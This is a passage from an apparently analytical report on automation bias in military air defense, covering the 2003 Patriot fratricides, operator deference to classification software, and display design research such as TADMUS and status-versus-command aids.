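The earlier assumption that the operator approves every correct flag was generous. Suppose he rejects 10 percent of correct flags along with 80 percent of false ones. On patrol, his check spares 39 harmless contacts and lets about two more hostile ones go, which is worthwhile unless letting a hostile contact go is more than 20 times as bad as shooting a harmless one. In the battle, the same check spares 20 harmless contacts and lets about 48 more hostile ones go, so it does more harm than good unless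 shooting a harmless contact is at least 2.4 times as bad as letting a hostile one go.

A check also adds little if the person is much worse than the machine at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones. Meyer and Kuchar measure this ability as d′ ("d-prime"), the distance in standard deviations between the bell curves for hostile and harmless contacts. If half of all contacts are hostile and missing a hostile contact is as bad as misidentifying a harmless one, a detector with a d′ of 1 is right about 69 percent of the time, and one with a d′ of 2 about 84 percent.

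An operator and an aid that each have a sensitivity (d′) of 1 can reach about 1.3 together, or roughly 74 percent correct. If the aid has a d′ of 2 and the operator 1, they can reach at most 2.06, or about 85 percent, which is barely better than the aid alone. An operator who trusts the strong aid too little will easily do worse than the aid alone. One who trusts a weak aid too much can do worse than without it.

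These figures assume that the operator and the software have separate information and that each has a fixed level of ability. In practice, an operator who is usually less accurate than the software may have information it lacks, such as that an airliner is running late. He should overrule the software when he has specific information like this, and be much more reluctant to do so when the identification merely looks wrong to him.

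### Is it wrong to defer to a better judge?

If the software is better than the operator at identifying contacts, he will often make fewer mistakes by following it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security, defines automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability justifies. An operator who defers exactly as much as the software's reliability justifies is not biased by that definition, even if he kills the wrong people in one case by following it.

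Jovchevski and colleagues agree that deference can be rational, particularly when a system far outperforms people and they cannot verify its output in a reasonable time. They think an operator who never looks at readily available contrary evidence may be negligent, because he exposes others to an avoidable risk. But negligence does not explain what is wrong when an operator looks at that evidence and follows the system anyway.

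Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is justified by what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the person feels. This is their reply to the objection that this operator lacks confidence in his own judgment and sensibly relies on a better one. They imagine a loan officer who thinks, without being sure, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. A scoring system rates the applicant as high risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few people with such incomes, but he follows it because it is usually right. In terms of Bayes' rule, he has used the system's average error rate when he had reason to expect a higher one for this applicant.

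In an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the proportion of tumor cells in samples with and without AI assistance. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted AI advice that contradicted their own assessment. This improved the estimate 29 times and made it worse 38 times. Because the split was so close and the experts could not know in advance whether the advice would help, the experiment is weak evidence that deferring was irrational.

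Another argument concerns autonomy, the ability to act on one's own beliefs. A radiologist who is confident that a growth looks dangerous, but discharges the patient because the software classified it as benign, acts against his own judgment. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that this argument does not apply to people who are unsure. For such people, the warning sign is trust that stays the same however many errors they see. Institutions can make this worse by demanding a long justification from anyone who departs from the software's advice, so that people stop seeing themselves as entitled to disagree.

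The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias undermines competence by discouraging people from reasoning and checking. This can worsen results even if deferring is the best choice for each individual contact. An operator who could once reject 80 percent of false flags may, after always deferring, gradually become able to reject only 10 percent.

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that armed forces keep a person in life-and-death decisions so that someone will consider the reasons for and against killing the particular people targeted. An operator who saw contrary evidence but can justify the decision only by saying that the system is usually reliable has not considered those reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues consider a wrongful death caused in this way more troubling than the same death caused by a fully autonomous weapon.

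That comparison is hard to defend to an airliner's passengers. If operators who follow the software shoot down fewer airliners than those who use their own judgment, a duty to use their own judgment leads to more deaths. The software's record is also evidence about the particular aircraft, as the patrol example shows. The argument is more convincing if the duty is to look for contrary evidence and weigh it properly, and Jovchevski and colleagues do allow an operator to follow the software after doing so. An operator who has neither the time nor a separate source to consult can hardly be failing in that duty.

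## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to him. In both shootdowns, the software reported an incoming missile, and the soldiers had little time to check the report and few independent sources to check it against.

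### A Tornado that matched a missile's flight profile

The Tornado, the second of a pair that had flown over Iraq, was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, just after it had begun its descent. The fullest public account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The investigators had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

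The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, and its crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on the screen then indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, was coming directly at them. The crew sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired in self-defense, as the rules of engagement allowed.

Patriot's software recognized hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending toward its base met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and matched to the known threat from Iraq.

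Broad classification criteria do the most harm when real attacks are rare. Suppose Iraq fired one anti-radiation missile for every 1,000 friendly aircraft that passed a battery, and the software mislabeled one friendly aircraft in 200. Even if the software caught every real missile, five of every six alerts would be false. The missing IFF reply did not add independent evidence, because the software had already used it to classify the track.

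The table lists the inquiry's findings on other possible safeguards. The last column is an inference from those findings.

| Safeguard | What happened | What the crew could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF (Mode 4) | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault | Nothing |
| Unencrypted IFF (Mode 1) | The battery had not loaded the codes | Nothing |
| Links to battalion headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States | Ask by radio through a nearby battery |
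| Safe return route | The published procedures took no account of the Patriot batteries | Nothing |
| Delay | The software would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed | Wait, and risk being hit if the missile was real |

The ground crew checked the Tornado's Mode 4 IFF equipment before the engines started and found it working, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft responded to any IFF query during the mission. A power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without IFF, but the airmen could not use them without knowing that their equipment had failed.

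The inquiry also listed the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor, which is harder to reconcile with a power failure. If the failure disabled the whole IFF system, the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either, so the codes could have helped only if the fault was limited to Mode 4.

According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time at less than ten seconds. (MANPRINT is the U.S. Army's program for fitting equipment to the people who use it.) The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as when the track first appeared and when it met all the criteria. The Ministry's figure seems safer, since Hawley gives his in passing. The difference matters because the crew might have had time to ask a neighboring battery one question in a minute, but not in ten seconds.

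### A pilot who fired at a Patriot battery

Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and the pilot fired a missile in response. Nobody was hurt. Ding (2024) writes in *Machine Failing* that the pilot destroyed the battery, while Fox News reported only that he bombed a radar.

Kahn and colleagues describe the pilot in this incident as mistaking a Patriot battery for an enemy missile system. His error followed one by the battery, which had wrongly tracked him. According to Ding, pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. A false identification can endanger the battery as well as the aircraft, even if the battery's crew never fires.

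### A ballistic missile that did not exist

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describes their solution in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Batteries kept the software in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The system could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

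In early April, the software reported a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare. But they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure.

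Hawley attributes the false ballistic-missile track to electromagnetic interference. Ding says more specifically that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine to produce a false ballistic-missile trajectory, which soldiers called a "ghost track."

The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted target. It searched for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18 and hit it. Hawley wrote in his 2007 report that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. He later described a different error, in which the software created a false target and nobody on the ground identified the F/A-18 at all.

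An IFF query would have been a poor check on that track, because it would have received no reply whether the track was a real ballistic missile or nothing at all. A second sensor covering the same area would have been more useful, but SpaceNews reported that a Pentagon advisory panel found no way to combine data from Patriot's radar and other sensors on the battlefield.

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the tactical director had enough evidence to abort and recommended that a general formally reprimand him. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair and the board's reasoning was an obvious example of hindsight bias. The director had little time to discover that his order had caused a launch and then realize that the target was false.

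### Two engagements out of eleven

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units during the invasion. Nine successfully engaged ballistic missiles and two shot down allied aircraft, a fratricide rate of 18 percent. Ding adds the F-16 incident, although the American pilot did the shooting, and gets three out of 12, or 25 percent.

Nine of the ten targets that crews engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, but the only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. Patriot's record against ballistic missiles therefore gave crews little reason to trust its other classifications.

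The 18 percent is a share of launches, so it does not measure how likely a Patriot was to shoot down a passing friendly aircraft. Eleven engagements are also too few for a precise estimate, since two in 11 is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 2 to 52 percent. The Army could see a serious problem without a precise estimate, but comparing the rate with that of another war or weapon would require many more cases.

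### From operator to supervisor

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who headed the Army's air-defense branch, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." He was worried about what he called "unwarranted trust in automation," Hawley recalled in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Hawley's team spent the summer and fall of 2004 reading investigation documents, interviewing people who knew the system and observing Patriot crews.

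Hawley traces that trust to the history of the automatic mode. Patriot's engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear attack, letting the computer control the engagement was a reasonable risk. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, where the airspace was more cluttered and misclassification was more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

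In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too quickly for operators to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army considered the results a success and came to rely on the mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then trained operators less and staffed crews with less experienced people. Hawley had warned of trouble in an unpublished 1992 paper.

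*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes a shift in the operator's job from using the system against one threat at a time to managing a pool of weapons while software does more of the work. A Patriot supervisor might therefore need to understand an unusual track better than earlier operators did, with less practice. According to Hawley, training still consisted largely of rote drills.

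This led Hawley to his best-known claim, that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." A crew that approves whatever the software recommends is not exercising its own judgment. The Tornado case fits this description fairly well. According to the Ministry of Defence, the crew launched the missile, and Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the target in semi-automatic mode.

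The claim is harder to support as a general description of Patriot crews. It implies that they rarely rejected a false target, but a list of engagements omits every target they declined to shoot. Patriot radars often locked on to friendly aircraft, and nearly all of those encounters ended without a launch. Crews may have caught some of these errors, or the software may have corrected itself first. Without a count of rejected targets, nobody can tell how much the crews' judgment helped prevent launches.

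Hawley's account deserves weight because he had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and predicted the problem. But Vane had asked him to explain how the branch got into this position, not to examine each shot again. Hawley therefore explained why crews deferred to the software but did not test whether a better-trained crew would have held its fire.

### What the Army changed and what remained

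The most immediate change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. This greatly reduced the risk to friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile could strike before the Air Force gave permission. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so it never became clear how much the rule weakened missile defense. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

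The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, but returning a launcher to ready no longer amounts to an order to fire. Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 launch, but it would have done less to protect the Tornado, because the Patriot crew in that case intended to fire.

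The Army also tried out a larger command post for each Patriot battalion, similar in concept to a warship's combat information center, so that decisions would no longer be left to two people in a van. The Army began training crews on incidents like those of 2003 and taught them to question the software's classifications. Hawley thought that perhaps the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong.

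In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, and the network dropped tracks or matched them incorrectly. Hawley thought the crews' poor preparation also made the trial a less reliable guide to the new equipment. In 2011, he quoted the Pentagon's director of operational testing as saying that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

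By 2017, Hawley still saw similar errors when tests departed from the script. Training was not much longer, and soldiers still changed jobs before they became proficient. He had also grown less sure that training could solve the problem, because he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. That doubt weakens his earlier explanation, because if even a well-trained person cannot supervise the system reliably, part of the problem is the job itself.

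### Software developed away from its users

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, looks for the cause in how the military bought its software years earlier. Under the "waterfall" method, engineers settle the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Users usually try it near the end, when major changes are expensive. Ding argues that the method leaves confusing displays in place, hides problems that users would have found, and makes known faults hard to correct.

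Ding presents this as an alternative to two older theories. Normal accidents theory holds that accidents are inevitable in systems with complicated interactions and little slack. High reliability theory holds that organizations can prevent them with experienced staff and a commitment to learning from failure. Ding thinks both pay too little attention to decisions that contractors and procurement officials make before a crew sees the system.

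Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the problem or added it to operators' training. The Defense Science Board reviewed the incidents and found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise," as Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reported. The board was puzzled that the problem had never led to a robust fix.

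Ding's second case is the Vincennes. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, wanted the Aegis display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems, and he argued about it so fiercely that he dared his boss to fire him. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the written software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. More than a decade later, the Vincennes crew still had to compare altitude figures over time to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

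Government auditors also criticized the Aegis tests in a report released three weeks after the airliner was shot down. They had done their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight is less likely to have shaped their criticism. Test crews could work out roughly where a threat would come from, when it would appear and what it would be, so they could pass without ever having to recognize an unexpected airliner.

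Jaffe's story is good evidence that the developers ignored a useful warning, but weaker evidence that his indicator would have saved the airliner, because Captain Rogers's air-defense adviser said he reacted to people rather than data.

Ding's theory fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 one. Testers knew about the anti-radiation-missile problem behind the first, whereas Ding concedes that the ghost tracks behind the second were relatively unpredictable and fit normal accidents theory. He could still draw more support from the F/A-18 case than he does. Commanders wanted to require human consent before firing, but the system had no suitable way to do this, so they improvised with the launchers. Earlier contact between users and developers might have produced something like Weapon Safe before the war.

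Ding's cases cannot show how much the waterfall method raises the risk. He examines three accidents involving software built this way, but many military systems of the period were developed the same way and never shot down a friendly aircraft. His one successful case is an Air Force tool for planning flights during the 2021 Kabul evacuation, which programmers repaired within 12 hours using feedback from users. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake there would have had different consequences.

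Ding also relies heavily on Hawley for his evidence about the Patriot, and Hawley blames the same development process that Ding blames. They therefore disagree less than their theories suggest, mainly over whether more experienced crews would have helped. Ding thinks such crews would still have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

### Would the Navy's approach have helped?

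Kahn and colleagues focus on doctrine, the official guidance on how to use a weapon. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. Navy training for the similar Aegis system emphasized human decisions, involved several qualified sailors in identifying a track, and warned that IFF equipment could fail. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on automation and the Navy more on people, and that both approaches carried risks.

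The British inquiry supports their view of the Army. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it listed the firing doctrine and rules of engagement as contributing factors. Ivor Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that the battery had been following its self-defense rules when it misidentified the Tornado. The crew was already doing what the Army had taught it, so better discipline would not have helped.

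The comparison with Aegis is much less well supported. The Navy manual that warns about IFF dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it may reflect lessons from that event. Kahn and colleagues also rely on the claim that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian, which the Navy's record does not support.

The crews also faced different problems. The Patriot crews were defending against missiles, while the Aegis cruiser Vincennes was fighting gunboats when an unidentified aircraft approached. The events, 15 years apart, involved different equipment and crew sizes. Kahn and colleagues do not compare how often each system wrongly engaged a friendly or civilian aircraft, either per engagement or per aircraft tracked. Their comparison shows that two services can govern similar automation differently, but it therefore cannot show which approach is safer.

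### What might have prevented each shootdown

The inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply from the Tornado would have kept the battery from classifying it as a missile and firing. The three explanations all concern how the Americans built and used Patriot, so none accounts for the IFF fault in the British aircraft. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. Either might have alerted the airmen to the fault before they flew home past the battery.

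On the American side, narrower classification criteria, a link to headquarters or a rule requiring outside permission could each have helped. Training on false alarms could also have helped if it had led the crew to wait, because the software would probably then have reclassified the track. But the crew believed a missile was heading for its own radar and had little evidence to the contrary, so it had little reason to wait. The Tornado shootdown is therefore a doubtful example of automation bias under the stricter definition, which requires that contrary evidence was available. Hawley uses the term more broadly, to mean unwarranted reliance on automation.

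Lack of vigilance is an even weaker explanation. The crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track, queried it and acted within the time they had. Before the missile launch against the F/A-18, the tactical director was also paying attention, but he misunderstood or forgot what his order would make the system do. Better knowledge of the automatic mode could have prevented that mistake, as could a control that kept an order to get ready from triggering a launch.

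## How does the display change the decision?

An operator whose console shows altitude only as a number has to remember the last value and compare it with the current one to tell whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, as the Vincennes crew had to. Suppose he sees an unidentified aircraft at 8,500 feet and confuses it with another contact that was at 10,000 feet. He will think it is descending, although every number on the screen is correct. An arrow beside the altitude would show him the direction without his having to remember or compare values.

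An arrow can also mislead, depending on the period over which the software measures the change in altitude. Suppose the software compares the current altitude with the altitude 30 seconds earlier. An aircraft climbs at 1,500 feet per minute for 20 seconds, then dives at 3,000 feet per minute for ten. It has gained 500 feet and lost 500, so the arrow indicates level flight while the aircraft is diving. A shorter period would reveal the dive sooner, but small radar errors would make the arrow flicker. A line that plots altitude over several minutes would show both the climb and the dive, but it takes up more of the screen and takes longer to read.

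### Changes that nobody notices

People often fail to notice even a large change in a scene if their attention is briefly elsewhere, which psychologists call change blindness. In *Verification of the Change Blindness Phenomenon While Managing Critical Events*, DiVita, Obermayer and colleagues (2004) tested for it with tasks like those of naval command personnel, on a combat display with eight objects of interest. On nearly a third of the trials, participants needed at least two attempts to pick out the object that had changed. On 15 percent, they chose wrongly three times and then did no better than chance.

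Someone only guessing would need more than one attempt on seven out of eight trials, so the participants had clearly noticed a good deal. But they were asked to pick the changed object, so they knew something had changed. A sailor on watch usually gets no such hint and may have far more than eight objects to follow.

*Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) reports that people sometimes detected changes on a busy display at a rate close to chance, even while watching it. They also overestimated how many changes they would notice. Smallman and St. John tested software that detected important changes and listed them in a table that stayed on the screen. An operator returning from a radio call could read in the table that an aircraft had turned toward the ship, instead of working it out from the map. With the table, people responded up to 80 percent faster and missed no changes.

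Another tool, an instant replay, let users watch the previous few minutes again at high speed. People did worse with it than with no tool at all, because new changes occurred while they were watching old ones. Many participants, and some of the researchers' colleagues, had expected the replay to help.

The table's perfect score depends on the software recognizing every change that matters. On a ship, someone has to decide in advance how sharp a turn or how large a change in speed must be to appear in the table. An operator who relies on the table may miss an aircraft whose maneuvers stay just below those limits, which is the kind of omission error that aviation researchers found with other alerting aids.

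### Why operators prefer displays that serve them worse

Smallman and St. John use "naive realism" to mean the mistaken belief that people can easily extract accurate information from a realistic picture. In their studies for the US Navy, users repeatedly preferred lifelike displays and expected to do better with them, but did worse.

One article compared small three-dimensional pictures of ships and aircraft with flat military symbols. Users liked the pictures, but they identified contacts better with the symbols in tests of naming, memory and search. Many aircraft look alike, so accurate pictures of them do too, whereas designers can make symbols as different as they want. A picture drawn at an angle also makes it hard to tell direction from tilt. In one example, two aircraft seem to be flying the same way, but one is flying level to the southeast and the other is descending to the east.

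Perspective views also distort distance. Depth shrinks faster than width toward the back of a scene, but viewers tend to judge both by the same scale, so they underestimate distances more as objects get farther away. People rarely notice this error in daily life because their judgment is accurate within arm's reach, but that accuracy doesn't help an officer decide whether an aircraft is close enough to fire a missile.

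The article mostly summarizes the researchers' own work. Its tasks required precise judgments, so a realistic view may still help someone understand the shape of a coastline. A clearer symbol can also spread a wrong identification faster, because a symbol that clearly means "hostile" is easy to read even when the aircraft is not hostile. The tests did not measure this danger.

### The TADMUS display

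Researchers in the Navy's TADMUS program built a display for the two officers who decide whether to fire, the captain and the tactical action officer. In earlier tests, officers had mixed up track numbers such as 7003 and 7033 and remembered climbing aircraft as descending. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype meant to organize data the ship already had while leaving as much of the decision as possible to the officers.

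When an officer selects an aircraft, one panel plots its altitude against its distance from the ship, so its past movements appear as a line. The same graph marks the area from which the aircraft could fire its weapons and the area that the ship's own weapons can reach. The panel also replays the aircraft's path each time an officer selects it. Unlike instant replay, which had poor results, the panel replays only one aircraft's path and leaves the line on the screen, so the officer does not have to watch the whole battle again.

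A timeline below the graph shows the responses that the ship's orders require, such as issuing a warning or jamming the aircraft's radar. Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison explain in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* that each response has a bar running from the farthest distance at which it would work to the nearest. A pointer moves along the bars as the aircraft approaches. The designers added this panel because most errors in the earlier tests were forgotten actions.

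Another panel lists the evidence for the current threat assessment, the evidence against it, and the assumptions an officer must make to accept it. For example, he may have to assume that an aircraft is carrying a weapon to treat it as a threat. Seeing that assumption listed might prompt him to send a friendly fighter to look. The panel is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence that supports what one already believes. Hutchins and colleagues cite a 1988 study of Army intelligence analysts in which displays that explicitly showed uncertainty about enemy positions reduced this bias.

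The display also directs attention through color, position and movement. In the later version that Morrison and colleagues describe, the map is pale so that the colored symbols stand out, and officers can remove layers they don't need. Current values are bright blue and older ones gray. A row of buttons ranks the most urgent contacts from left to right. The buttons move when the order changes, which may draw an officer's attention from a contact he has watched for too long. Each alert shows its age instead of the time it occurred, so officers have one less subtraction to do.

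Any ranking of contacts affects which ones an officer checks, and a contact left off the list gets less attention. Officers who tried the prototype asked for a longer list and the ability to override both the priorities and the threat assessments.

### What the TADMUS display changed

Eight expert Navy teams worked through four crowded, ambiguous peacekeeping scenarios. Each team used the prototype alongside its usual displays in two scenarios and only the usual displays in the other two. Observers who checked once a minute found the officers looking at the prototype 66 percent of the time.

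| What the researchers measured | Result with the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts identified early and midway through | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Contacts warned or illuminated with radar | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of sensor data | Significantly fewer |
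| Share of conversation about critical contacts | No significant difference |

Five independent experts decided which contacts were critical. These contacts may have been obvious with any display by the end of a scenario, so it makes sense that the benefit came earlier, when a crew still has more options.

The conversations suggest that the officers were using the data on the prototype. They asked fewer questions about speed, altitude and radar emissions, which it showed. They asked just as often where a contact was on the map, because the prototype had no link to the map. They also asked just as often whether an aircraft had responded to a warning. Hutchins and colleagues describe a timeline that uses color to mark completed actions, but Morrison and colleagues write that the version in the test did not show whether the crew had taken an action.

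None of these measures counts the harmless aircraft that a team wrongly treated as threats. A crew might take more defensive actions because it recognizes attackers sooner, or because it has become more willing to act against any contact. The closer agreement with the experts about critical contacts and the unchanged number of warnings both make the first explanation more likely. But the test does not show that the display would prevent another shootdown of an airliner.

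Officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7, and rated the evidence panel highly as a way to avoid shooting friends and neutrals. These ratings are weaker evidence than the measured results, because Smallman and St. John found that people often prefer displays that make them perform worse. The officers relied mostly on the quick summaries in the upper half of the prototype, and thought the evidence panel helped most when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

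The researchers could not test each panel separately, so it is unclear how much the altitude graph or the evidence list contributed. Officers disliked the panel that compared each contact with typical values for threats and non-threats, and they did not use it as intended. It was meant to support pattern matching, the method they use most. The designers left it out of the next version.

### Should an aid describe the situation or recommend an action?

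A status display describes a situation, and a command display gives the user an instruction for responding to it. "Descending, no IFF reply, 12 miles" is status information, while "engage track 12" is a command. Hutchins and colleagues argue that an officer who sees only the command has to find reasons for it before he can responsibly obey.

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) compared aids that supplied status information with aids that recommended an identification, using a simulated air-defense task in which people identified aircraft. Wrong output did more harm when it was a recommendation.

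Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, found a similar difference among pilots whose aircraft were collecting ice. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a status display, one had a command display and one had no aid. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) gives more details of the experiment. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches: eight with ice on the wings, eight with ice on the tail and four with no ice. The status display showed where the ice was, and the command display showed how to respond. The information was right 70 percent of the time.

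The location of the ice matters because a pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose, but from a tail stall by raising it. Accurate information from either display helped pilots deal with the ice. When the information was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than those with no aid. The harm was greater with the command display, and also when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

Bragg and colleagues report that pilots stalled 30 percent of the time without an aid, 18 percent with accurate information and 89 percent with inaccurate information. At 70 percent reliability, the rates with an aid average about 39 percent, worse than with no aid. The aid would have to be right about 83 percent of the time to match the unaided rate. This calculation assumes that the approaches with wrong information were no harder than the others and that pilots would trust a more reliable aid to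 the same degree. The published rates also combine the two displays, so a status display might match the unaided rate at a lower reliability.

In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) had eighteen people match enemy targets with friendly units that could attack them. Some aids only organized the relevant information, while others recommended decisions, and the aids were right either 60 or 80 percent of the time. People were faster with correct automation than without automation. At 80 percent reliability, errors by the aid reduced accuracy more when it recommended a decision than when it only organized information. At 60 percent, errors by both kinds of aid reduced accuracy, so the advantage of an information aid may depend on its reliability.

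All three experiments found that wrong recommendations can do more damage than wrong information, but the researchers' advice to designers differs. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. In a 2002 paper, Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, suggested that a command display may be better when a pilot must respond immediately, even at the risk of a wrong action, and a status display may be better when a mistake would have very severe consequences or the pilot has more time.

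An air-defense crew can face both conditions at once. A missile may arrive in little more than a minute, and firing at the wrong contact may kill hundreds of people. Separate displays for separate decisions could help. One would recommend actions the crew can reverse, such as turning the ship or sending another query. The other would show only evidence when the crew is considering whether to fire.

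In *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), the human-factors researcher Mary Cummings warns against high levels of automation in military command tasks with short deadlines. She argues that a deadline makes people even less likely to look for evidence against a computer's solution. She prefers software that does the repetitive work and keeps the operator active in the decision. This is reasonable for a planned missile strike, but a crew defending itself may not have time to work through the choice.

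Information and recommendations are also hard to separate in air defense. The label "hostile" is a description, but if the rules permit a crew to fire at hostile tracks, it is very close to a recommendation to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol indicating an incoming missile and needed no further advice to fire. Even the TADMUS prototype showed whether its software classified a contact as a threat. To make a true status display, a designer has to show the evidence behind such a label, not just remove the word "engage".

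### Do reliability figures and explanations help?

An operator who knows that an aid is right 80 percent of the time still does not know whether its current answer is right. A display can help by showing a confidence level for each answer.

How a display presents reliability also matters. In *Beyond Identity*, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) tested displays for a soldier's combat identification aid that showed its reliability as a pie chart or a mesh pattern, either combined with the identification or separate from it. The format affected how well people's reliance on the aid matched its actual reliability. A reliability figure in a manual or a far corner of the screen may therefore do little to help a soldier looking through a rifle sight.

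The best evidence for showing an aid's changing confidence comes from a later icing experiment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*, tested two groups of 15 instructor pilots on 28 simulated approaches each. One group knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other also saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more correctly. Its pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response if that response was not working.

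In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had people use an AI model to predict whether someone's income was above a certain level. Confidence scores helped people trust the model more when it was more likely to be right, but did not make their final decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks, because otherwise they have no better answer when its confidence is low.

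The two experiments may differ because the pilots had more evidence of their own. They could feel the simulated aircraft shake and see whether their response was working, while people guessing a stranger's income had little beyond the data already in the model. On a warship, showing low confidence in a "hostile" label would be most useful if the crew could then ask a controller or another ship, since a crew with no other source might just become more anxious.

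A confidence score can be wrong. If a system marks 100 labels as 90 percent certain, about ten should turn out to be incorrect. If 30 are incorrect, the score makes operators trust bad labels more than they should. Designers can test the score against past contacts, but the result may not hold in a new area or against an enemy who behaves differently.

Explanations have mixed effects too. Romeo and Conti found in their 2025 review that explanations meant to reduce automation bias can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical, too demanding or too simple. The risk was greatest for less experienced professionals who knew little about AI. An explanation such as "high speed, inbound, no IFF reply" may sound convincing to a new operator who doesn't know how many harmless aircraft fit it.

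On the other hand, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that people followed wrong AI advice less often when an explanation made the advice much easier to check. Participants solved mazes with an AI's help, and a good explanation saved them from tracing the whole route themselves. This agrees with the cockpit experiments, where people mostly failed to check because checking took effort. A useful explanation from an identification aid would point to something the operator can quickly confirm elsewhere, such as a civil IFF code or a climb, rather than just make the label sound reasonable.

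### Airbus and Boeing

Airbus and Boeing differ on whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. On most modern Airbus airliners, the software normally blocks commands that would stall the aircraft or bank it too steeply. On Boeing's comparable aircraft, the controls resist such commands, but the pilot can overcome the resistance by using more force.

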